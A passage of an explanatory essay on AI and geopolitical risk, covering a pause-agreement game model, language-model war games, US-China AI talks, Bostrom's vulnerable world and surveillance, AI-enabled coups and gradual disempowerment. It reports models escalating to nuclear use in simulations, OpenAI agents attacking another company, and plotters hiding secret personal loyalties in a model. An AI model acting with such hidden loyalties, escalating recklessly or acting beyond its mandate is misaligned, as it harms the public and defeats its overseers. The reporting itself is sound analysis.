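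There is also evidence of narrow escapes, including the Cuban Missile Crisis. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the Cold War record to governments managing a continuously high risk, sometimes only barely. Governments had hours to decide, ways to communicate, and a shared sense of which actions might bring nuclear retaliation. They could also keep some distance from the local forces they supported. If AI shortened the time available to decide or made it harder to tell what was happening, the same weapons might be less effective at keeping the peace.

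### An agreement that weakens with time

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies the logic of shifting power to a possible agreement between two countries to pause the development of more capable AI. He starts from Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project under which the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 and restart in 2040. His main finding is that such an agreement can become harder to sustain even if both countries obey it and the gap between them stays the same.

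In the model, a country that cheats late in the pause advances faster than one that cheats at the start, because it has more computing power. Both countries stop trying to improve their systems during the pause, but they continue building data centres and buying chips. Computing power doubles every six months, while research capacity doubles only once a year because extra chips bring diminishing returns.

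The weaker country begins six months behind and makes 81% of its initial progress by picking up the leader's methods. This kind of progress slows as the gap narrows, so a secret programme launched at the start of the pause would take 12 months to catch up. The leader would have that long to discover the programme and restart its own. If the secret programme began a year into the pause, the leader would have only 8.6 months.

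In Gan's model, if both countries pause, each gets a payoff of 2.5. If both race, each gets 1.0, because racing is expensive and more likely to end in catastrophe. If only one races, it gets 3.2 and its rival gets 0.6. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

With monitoring, a side that cheats and is caught in time ends up in a race and gets 1.0. If the chance of being caught in time is *q*, cheating is worth 1.0*q* + 3.2(1 − *q*) on average, and pausing is at least as good as cheating when *q* is about 32% or more. If the leader has *w* months to respond and monitoring discovers a secret programme at a rate of *m* per month, then *q* = 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>. This reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383, so the less time the leader has to respond, the higher the rate of discovery has to be.

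But monitoring costs each country 27*m*, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from pausing together instead of racing. This limits *m* to 1.5/27, or about 0.056. The two conditions are compatible only if

*w* ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months.

The weaker country's catch-up time falls below this critical window at month 18.9, and the agreement then stops being worth what it costs:

| Month of the pause | Months needed to catch up | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
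|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

Racing pays 1.0, so at month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring.

If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8. At that point, less time remains in the planned three-year pause than a cheat would need to catch up, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. A two-month delay in restarting would end the agreement in month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the countries promised to do equal amounts of safety research and verified it, cooperation would be more valuable and last until month 25.5.

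Similar rivals have more trouble reaching an agreement. If the weaker country had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months. No agreement could then begin at the original cost of monitoring, but one could at half that cost.

These dates depend on illustrative assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he puts on survival and on control of AI, and he also chose the cost of monitoring for illustration. When he replaces the assumed chances of catastrophe with the much higher chances in the AI Futures Project's scenario, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would rather fall behind than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible.

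In the model, being overtaken during the pause is also a serious loss in itself. In Gan's own calculation, a leader that waited out the full three years would still reach the final level of capability first, so cheating by the weaker country would not be decisive if only the final result mattered. The amount of monitoring that deters a rational cheat would still miss 68% of attempts, which may be more than a nervous government will accept. The calculation also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, which Gan notes is one explanation for why arms control is rare.

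The direction of the effect is easier to believe than the dates. The direction depends only on research capacity growing while the costs and benefits of the agreement stay the same, not on the exact payoffs. Gan's game ends in a race and gives neither country the option of attacking the other's data centres. Whether such a race led to war would depend on how large and sudden a shift in power the two governments expected from it.

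### Language models in simulated crises

AI could also affect a crisis through the advice it gives. Researchers have tested this by having language models play governments in war games.

Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns. They tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in games that began with a neutral setting, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated to some extent, in ways that were hard to predict, and tended to build up their arms. A few games ended in the use of nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

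A newer experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, used stronger models and a more dangerous situation. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Their actions did not have to match their statements, and their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games, although all-out attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline, much as the theory of preventive war would predict for a player running out of chances.

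These figures don't measure how likely a real AI adviser is to recommend a nuclear strike. Payne ran only 21 games, built them around severe crises, and did not have people play the same games for comparison. The models may have treated the exercise as fiction, where crises usually get worse. Developers have since released newer models.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, play a fictional crisis between the United States and China, then asked OpenAI's models to simulate the teams. The models and the experts made broadly similar choices, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario affected them significantly. An adviser that usually agrees with experts could be more dangerous than an obviously reckless one, because officials would learn to trust it before the rare case in which it was wrong.

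### Smaller wars

Most research on AI and war concerns the great powers. Kempkey and colleagues argue that civil wars, proxy wars and fights between smaller countries deserve more attention, partly because they can draw the great powers in. In 2024, there were 61 active conflicts involving at least one state, the most since records began in 1946.

To estimate the risk of direct escalation, they multiply four quantities: the rate of smaller conflicts, the share that draw in great powers on opposite sides, the share of those that put the powers under pressure to escalate, and the share of those in which de-escalation fails. They don't put numbers on these, but as an illustration, suppose there are 60 conflicts a year, 5% draw in opposing great powers, 2% of those create serious pressure to escalate, and de-escalation fails in 10% of those. The risk of a great-power war is then 0.6% a year,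 or about 17% over 30 years. If de-escalation failed 20% of the time, the 30-year risk would be about 30%. A modest decline in crisis management, from 90% success to 80%, can therefore raise the risk as much as doubling the number of smaller conflicts.

Kempkey and colleagues judge that more small wars would make a great-power war more likely as AI advances. Automated weapons and faster decisions could leave the great powers less time to restrain the forces they support, and faked videos could make it harder for leaders to know what has happened. Small wars also let armies test new weapons, which encourages their rivals to build more. But AI could also improve crisis management and help monitor ceasefires. The effect of battlefield AI depends partly on whether it favours attackers or defenders.

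They also expect small wars to make catastrophic terrorism more harmful, because fighters learn skills that they can't get from a manual. In Mexico, drone attacks by drug cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Investigators have looked into reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones, but the attacks had increased before those reports appeared, and the skills did not involve AI. Their third suggestion, which they say is the most speculative, is that small wars could lead to a loss of control over AI by pushing desperate governments to use unreliable systems.

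They judge the direction of each effect but not its size, and they assume that smaller countries and armed groups will get access to highly capable AI. The paper doesn't estimate the risk of direct conflict between great powers, so it can't show that small wars are nearly as dangerous as such a conflict. But it makes a reasonable case that people have assumed a large difference between the two without checking.

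### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have started to discuss some of these dangers. Their officials talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After President Trump met President Xi in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

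The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said on 10 November that the US and China aimed to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough.

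The most specific result of the talks was a verbal agreement. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's account did not mention any limits on military systems. The new understanding covers more kinds of military action than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which said that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. It is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation and leave the strikes to software. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge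 of military AI*.

By the start of December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to a forum and an alert channel, and they had an unwritten understanding about military decisions. Coverage of the Shenzhen meeting describes no formal session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi were due to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce was set to expire on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

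An alert channel could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, for example if one country's AI agents broke into the other's networks without orders. It would do little about a commitment problem. Neither country has agreed to declare its computing power or admit inspectors, both of which Plan A would require, or to limit how fast it advances. American chip restrictions could slow China's progress without its consent. In Gan's model, cutting the weaker country's research speed by a quarter lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5. That gives the leader a little more time to respond, but the restrictions are also one of the main disputes the two governments are trying to keep from escalating.

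## How the gap can lead to coercive control, and whether both dangers can be avoided

When people fail to handle a danger by agreement, they may accept a government that handles it by force. Citizens who fear cheap weapons of mass destruction might agree to surveillance of everyone for protection. Rulers could also impose coercive control against citizens' wishes if machines did the work of the soldiers, officials and taxpayers they now depend on. These possibilities rest on different assumptions, so either could happen without the other.

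### Control as protection

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Building a nuclear weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to build one from some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. A government could ban nuclear physics, but scientists would leak the method or rediscover it, and nobody could remove all the glass and metal from a country. After explosions had destroyed a few cities, governments would probably turn to paid informants, police raids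 and constant monitoring. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, because in the alternative society splits into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they have sufficiently left the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition has three features:

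- States cannot reliably detect and stop every individual or small group that prepares a serious crime.
- No reliable mechanism gets governments to cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have a wide range of motives, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The first two features are limits on institutional competence, so the hypothesis amounts to a claim that the social competence a civilisation needs will one day jump far above what it has. The remedy depends on what goes wrong:

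| Danger | Bostrom's example | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost anyone can cause mass destruction | Easily made nuclear weapons | Extremely effective policing before the act, in every country |
| States gain by attacking first | Weapons that make a first strike safe | Global governance |
| Very many people gain from an act that does a little harm | A climate far more sensitive to emissions | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |

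No one has shown that a black ball exists. Bostrom leaves the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to take the possibility seriously. The energy of a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only about $50,000 if bought as electricity, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, where fire is unknown. Its inhabitants would have no reason to suspect danger until they had learned enough chemistry to start a blaze that consumed everything around it.

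Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups. Nielsen points out that an invention's danger also depends on what else exists. Fire, for example, does less harm in a city with fire engines and fire-resistant materials. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, objects to the urn metaphor. Technologies build on one another, so researchers could map which lines of work lead towards dangerous ones and steer away in time. A good map would also help anyone who wanted to find the dangerous technologies. Since the vulnerable world hypothesis covers every technology people could ever invent, no ordinary test can settle it.

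Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would use such a weapon. Shrinking this group would help surprisingly little, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the group then prevents devastation only if the number needed lies between the group's new size and its old one. That interval covers about 0.3 (log<sub>10</sub> 2) of one of the six tenfold ranges, so the risk falls by about 5 percentage points. Bostrom suggests that halving the group would cut the risk by 5% or 10%.

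Ćirković replies that the group has no fixed size because totalitarian rule radicalises people, so universal surveillance could create some of the attackers it was supposed to stop. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. Bostrom's calculation, in which halving the group lowers the risk by only about 5 points, also implies that doubling it raises the risk by about the same amount.

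Less drastic measures can also fail against the worst technology Bostrom can imagine. Secrecy doesn't stop rediscovery, governments can't restrict materials that are already everywhere, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. But for engineered pathogens, he suggests background checks in some laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody needs a private synthesis machine. Another option is *defensive acceleration*, or developing protective technologies faster. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that this approach may be hopeless if some future weapons are much easier to build than to defend against. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

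Bostrom describes a last resort, a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings and passes suspicious ones to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that if the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

Such a system would need to be almost perfect. If there were 8,000 would-be attackers and it stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. If it also wrongly flagged one person in a thousand each year, officers would have to investigate about 8 million innocent people. Catching the last eight attackers would normally mean flagging even more people by mistake. Bostrom expects that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would strongly support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real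 plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would be 800,000 innocent prisoners.

A government could not build this system within days of a dangerous discovery, so it would have to build it beforehand. Bostrom suggests that it could avoid using the system's full capability until an emergency. But a later government would inherit the system and could decide for itself what counted as an emergency.

Nielsen asks whether people could design surveillance that protected liberty. He observes that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about the typical citizen, yet technology companies have done individuals much less harm than he would have expected. He thinks designers have barely tried outside oversight, or dividing the work among competing organisations with different motives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests using AI monitors whose memories are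 wiped. These ideas could limit routine abuse, but they all depend on someone being able to enforce the limits on whoever runs the system. Apple has no police force and has to obey the courts, whereas a government that controlled both the cameras and the courts would have police and no independent court to stop it.

A pandemic that killed billions could start in a single country without such policing. Bostrom therefore argues that other countries would have reason to treat that country like a failed state that shelters terrorists, even if it had refused the policing to protect privacy. Global governance could compel it to take part. A superpower dominant enough to impose the system on everyone in an emergency would also be enough for his argument, although rivals who saw this coming would have a motive for preventive war.

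Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use stronger surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government under a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh these dangers. His argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone opposes, but a microphone worn around the neck would probably record other acts too.

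### Rulers who need fewer people

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes a danger that doesn't depend on anyone wanting protection. According to its summary, even dictators now rely on others, because armies need personnel and governments need civil servants. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the city, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his soldiers against the protesters in Beijing, but other commanders carried out the order.

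Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. If copies of one AI model do the officers' jobs, their decisions are no longer independent. A model with a 5% chance of refusing would comply 95% of the time, and all 50 copies might comply together. The same uniformity could protect a democracy if developers trained the model to refuse illegal orders and it did so reliably, because a plotter could not simply replace a copy that refused with a more willing one.

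Leaders could therefore try to obtain AI systems loyal to them personally. Someone could also hide such loyalty in a model during development, so that it appears to serve a company or an army while favouring one person. Davidson and colleagues warn that senior officials in a government or AI project might also keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons, persuade people and attack computer networks. Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, describes three ways a group might then seize power: turning an existing army against the government, building private armed forces controlled by AI, or winning office and using AI to dismantle the checks on it.

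The scenario assumes that AI systems surpass the best human experts in the skills needed to seize power. It also assumes that armies and governments have given machines enough authority, or that a private group could build enough weapons without being stopped. Plotters would also need dependable AI, and in July 2026 OpenAI could not keep its own agents from attacking another company. This unreliability offers only limited reassurance, because an unreliable system might still do great damage in a failed coup, and developers are working hard to make AI more dependable.

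Davidson and colleagues recommend rules against misuse, audits for secret loyalties, and sharing the most advanced systems among several parties. Governments should also buy the AI for critical functions from several independent suppliers. That would restore some of the independence that 50 separate officers provide, as long as the suppliers did not train their models in the same way.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose their influence even if nobody plotted against them. Economies and states serve human interests partly because people steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because they can't function without people. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI did most of the work, companies would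 have less reason to pay people, who would then have less money to influence what companies produced.

Governments would face a similar change. They have often provided schools and extended political rights when they needed educated workers, willing soldiers and taxpayers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would need its citizens less, while automated police could make it easier to put down a revolt. Competition would push governments to replace people with AI, because a country that kept people in every important job might fall behind one that didn't. Elections might continue, with politicians relying on AI to draft laws and explain what they mean.

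Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people remain comfortable but decide less and less, from absolute disempowerment, in which they can no longer get basic necessities. AI-run businesses might bid up the price of land, energy or raw materials beyond what people can afford. The pressures also reinforce one another. For example, companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits lobbying against rules that would protect workers.

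The closest historical test is the "rentier state", which gets most of its income from sources such as oil and needs little from its taxpayers. The political scientist Michael Ross has found that oil helps autocrats stay in power, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over long periods in a 2011 study, found no general tendency for oil to cause autocracy. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered oil and has remained one. That suggests institutions that are already strong can survive a government becoming financially independent of its citizens.

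Retired people also show that a group can do well without working or fighting for the state. In many democracies they receive large pensions because they vote, and often because younger relatives support their claims. Voting might protect everyone else in the same way after automation. But a vote counts only if officials accept the result and the army obeys them, so Kulveit and colleagues could answer that other people's labour still sustains the system that protects pensioners. The disagreement is about whether legal rights can outlast the state's dependence on its people, which helped create those rights, and nobody has yet seen a society where almost no one's work was needed.

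### What surveillance has done so far

Mass surveillance used to require a huge number of people. By 1989 the Stasi had about 90,000 full-time employees and even more informers in a country of 16 million. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI greatly reduces the number of people needed, and police can use the results to act against opponents in advance. The paper's examples include China's Social Credit System, which it describes as scoring behaviour from large amounts of data, although in practice the system has mostly been a patchwork of official blacklists and local trials. Police departments in the United States have also used predictive systems, and companies sell surveillance technology around the world.

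The best evidence on whether such technology suppresses protest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman combined news records of about 9,000 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with a database of almost 3 million government contracts. They found that local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI in the months after unrest in their area.

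Unrest often dies down on its own, so comparing protests before and after these purchases would be misleading. The economists instead used the weather, which affects how many people protest but doesn't depend on what the police have bought. Weather that normally encouraged protest led to less unrest in places where the police had already bought more of the technology. The economists also found that companies with these contracts later developed more new software, so repression and innovation supported each other.

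This is stronger evidence than a list of worrying products, but it covers only one country, which was already authoritarian. It also measures unrest through news reports, which that country censors, and it predates the spread of language models. In November 2022, people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID restrictions despite dense networks of cameras, and the government abandoned most of the restrictions within weeks. The technology may have made protest less common without making it impossible or useless.

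Democracy was declining worldwide as this technology spread. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg that collects expert ratings of political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. About 72% of the world's people lived in an autocracy, and 45 countries were becoming more autocratic.

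V-Dem dates the start of this wave to about 25 years earlier, long before police could buy accurate facial recognition, so AI can't have started it. Many of the governments involved weakened courts, harassed journalists or changed election rules, none of which requires AI. AI could still have made the decline faster or harder to reverse. Comparing how much AI different countries use would not settle whether it did, because the Chinese study shows that authorities buy it in response to political threats. A useful test would compare similar governments that bought AI at different times and check whether repression was already increasing before the purchase.

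### Does escaping one danger lead to the other?

Schmachtenberger thinks that if many people have very powerful technology, some will eventually cause a catastrophe, but that a central authority with enough power to prevent this would make dystopia likely. He calls for a "third attractor", a stable way of organising society that avoids both. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's, except that he considers Bostrom's remedy dystopian.

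The same conflict appears in practical proposals. Sharing advanced AI among several parties makes it harder for a small group to seize power but gives more people access to dangerous capabilities. Restricting access to one trusted organisation reverses both effects.

A trade-off doesn't mean that every choice is equally bad. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 2% a year without surveillance. Each additional level of surveillance halves that risk, but it also adds to the yearly risk of a tyranny that nobody can remove. With weak oversight each level adds 0.3 percentage points, and with strong oversight it adds 0.1. These numbers are invented to show how the trade-off works:

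| Level of surveillance | Risk of catastrophe | Total risk, weak oversight | Total risk, strong oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00% | 2.00% | 2.00% |
| 1 | 1.00% | 1.30% | 1.10% |
| 2 | 0.50% | 1.10% | 0.70% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 1.15% | 0.55% |
| 4 | 0.13% | 1.33% | 0.53% |

With weak oversight, the lowest possible risk is 1.1% a year, or more than 40% over 50 years. Surveillance beyond the level that gives this minimum only replaces one danger with the other, as Schmachtenberger fears. Strong oversight lowers the minimum to about 0.53% a year, or 23% over 50 years, and allows more protection. How far people can escape both dangers therefore depends on how well they can constrain those doing the surveillance, which requires social competence.

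The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson are more hopeful in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They plot the power of a country's state against the power of its society. If the state is much stronger than society, it becomes despotic. If the state is too weak, people live with disorder or under the control of local strongmen and oppressive customs. Liberty survives in a corridor between the two, where state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. The corridor widens as they grow stronger, so a more capable state isn't necessarily a step towards despotism.

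*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (2025), by Justin Bullock, Samuel Hammond and Séb Krier, argues that artificial general intelligence could push a country out of the corridor on either side. Governments could strengthen the state by using it for surveillance and for decisions that officials now make with some discretion. If it spread quickly to companies and private groups, they might become able to ignore or outperform the state, which would then lose authority. The paper proposes technical safeguards, organisations that combine human and machine decisions, and rules that can adapt.

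This makes Schmachtenberger's dilemma less rigid, because citizens could also use AI, for example to check on their government. But the corridor describes politics within countries, and two countries could both be well inside it and still fight each other over a rapid shift in power. Kulveit and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that society would keep pace with the state, since much of society's power has come from the state's need for people.

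### An attempt to map the corridor

In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) tried to plot the paths of twelve countries up to 2020 with data, which Acemoglu and Robinson had not done for any country. He had four models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Qwen 2.5 72B, go through each country's history one decade at a time. Each model first listed the events and trends that affected the power of the state or society, then scored the power of each from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of descriptions. Songhori also gave each model its own scores for earlier decades. The exercise cost about $15.

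The averages mostly match the book. Britain stayed in the corridor throughout, China left it after 1949 and Iran after 1979, and Chile left with the 1973 coup and later returned. Revolutions in China and Iran briefly strengthened society, but the new states soon overpowered it. Zambia was an exception. Songhori expected it to be a weak state below the corridor, but the models placed it inside because of its peaceful transfers of power since 1991.

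To check the scores, Songhori compared Claude Opus 4.8's with V-Dem's ratings. A rank correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall in the same order, and 0 means no relationship. Comparing levels is an easy test, because both measures may simply rise over time. Comparing changes from one decade to the next is harder:

| Country | Society, levels | Society, changes | State, levels | State, changes |
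|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Iran | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| France | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| United Kingdom | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| United States | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.15 |

For France and Britain, the models' scores for changes in state power show almost no agreement with V-Dem's. This is partly because V-Dem measures control of territory, which hardly changes in an established state, while the models were scoring something broader. Where the two do agree, the models may be repeating V-Dem's ratings from their training data. The four models also agreed only moderately with one another about changes. For state power, their agreement was 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement, and for India's state it was only 0.16.

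An early mistake can also carry over into later decades because each model sees its previous scores. The paper describes the Congolese state's power as peaking under Mobutu and then collapsing around independence in 1960, but Mobutu did not take full power until 1965. Songhori drew the edges of the corridor for illustration, so the map can't show how close a country is to leaving the corridor. The scores end in 2020, before AI could have had much of the effect that Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe. The method is an easy way to generate historical questions for experts, but it can't show whether AI is narrowing the corridor.

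### Other possible outcomes

Conflict and control can happen together. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments skilled at taxation, conscription and propaganda. Better domestic surveillance could therefore make a country more dangerous to its neighbours, although it might also make arms agreements easier to verify. A state that can prevent every private attack may still start a nuclear war, so the first part of Bostrom's remedy could make the second part more urgent.

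People could also lose control of their future without a war or a dictator. In the milder form of gradual disempowerment, crime is low, public services work well and the economy grows, while voters steadily lose influence. Nobody needs to threaten them, so this would not be coercion in the usual sense. It would still be a serious loss, and people might notice it late because the usual signs of failure would be missing.

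Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences doubts that people would stay so passive. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but overlook feedback that could stop it. The Luddites smashed textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines two decades later. In 2023 Hollywood writers went on strike partly to win limits on AI use. Displaced workers today are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise. He also expects countries to take different paths, which would make a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

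Jedlička uses "social singularity" to mean the point when people's expectations of advanced AI become strong enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, much as a rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail. Fear of losing control might lead to laws, strikes or sabotage that stop the technology from being built. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the technology, and people who have lost work or independence because of it.

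He shows that a smooth decline isn't the only possibility, but he doesn't estimate how likely a backlash is or say under what conditions it would succeed. He acknowledges that a government could suppress a revolt and come out stronger. The British authorities crushed the Luddites, and Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. A backlash could also turn violent and become a form of the conflict it was supposed to prevent.

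Whether resistance works may depend on when it happens. Hollywood writers could bargain because studios still needed their scripts, and the Moscow coup failed because its leaders still needed soldiers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, protesters will lose that leverage as machines take over the work. People who want to restrain AI would then be most likely to succeed while employers and governments still depend on them, which is also when the loss of influence is hardest to see.

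## Whether slower or faster technical progress reduces the danger

If institutions can't keep up with technology, slowing it would seem to give them time, but it also exposes people to existing dangers for longer. Which effect is larger depends on where the danger comes from and on whether people use the extra time to protect themselves.

### Danger from waiting and danger from moving

State hazard is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time from having a given level of technology in use. A stockpile of nuclear warheads creates state hazard because every year brings another chance of an accident or a war. Step hazard is the chance of catastrophe from moving to a new level. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) recounts that physicists worried until the first nuclear test in 1945 that a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. The calculations behind this fear were flawed, but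 if they had been right, the danger would have come from the test itself, and delaying it by twenty years would only have postponed the disaster.

A pause prevents step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Slower progress spreads the same steps over more years, which adds state hazard and usually leaves step hazard unchanged. A reader of Leopold Aschenbrenner's forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019) compared the problem to crossing a street in the rain. Running keeps you drier because you spend less time outside. But if the raindrops hung still, you would hit the same number at any speed.

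### Why going faster could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that earlier economic models treated technological stagnation as perfectly safe, which it isn't if any dangerous technology already exists. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high".

The simplest form of their model, in the version that Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) released a year earlier, has only state hazard. The yearly hazard *δ* depends on the level of technology *A*. Adding up the hazard over all future years gives the cumulative risk *X*, and the chance of never having a catastrophe is e<sup>−*X*</sup>. If *v* is the speed at which technology advances, a society spends 1/*v* years on each unit of progress, so

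*X* = ∫ *δ*(*A*) / *v*(*A*) d*A*.

Suppose the world must spend a century passing through a stage in which the hazard is 0.5% a year. The cumulative hazard is 0.5, and the chance of survival is 61%. If the world passes through twice as fast, the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the chance of survival is 78%. If technology stopped in the middle of the stage, the hazard would stay at 0.5% a year, and the chance of surviving a thousand years would be less than 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the same point by imagining a shock that returns the world to 1924. Life might be safer at first, but people would have to go through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

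If the hazard never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain eventually, whatever the pace of progress, but faster progress can bring it sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) therefore note in their slides that concern for the near future can be a reason to slow down, which reverses the usual assumption about who should favour caution.

So far nothing in the model says that the danger will ever fall. The second part of the argument supplies a reason, which is that safety is a luxury. A planner decides what fraction *x* of the possible consumption *A* people enjoy, and gives up the rest for safety. The hazard is

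*δ* = *δ̄* *A*<sup>*α*</sup> *x*<sup>*β*</sup>,

where *δ̄* sets the overall scale. Since *α* is positive, better technology is more dangerous if policy stays the same. Since *β* is larger than *α*, a society that holds its consumption constant and spends all further growth on safety becomes safer.

A poor society consumes everything it can, and its danger rises. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they give up a larger share of what they could consume for safety, and the danger then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this rise and fall an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as countries grow richer. Expecting a richer future also makes the planner more careful now.

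The danger falls fast enough to allow permanent survival only if each doubling of consumption adds less to people's wellbeing than the doubling before it. Economists' usual estimates satisfy this condition.

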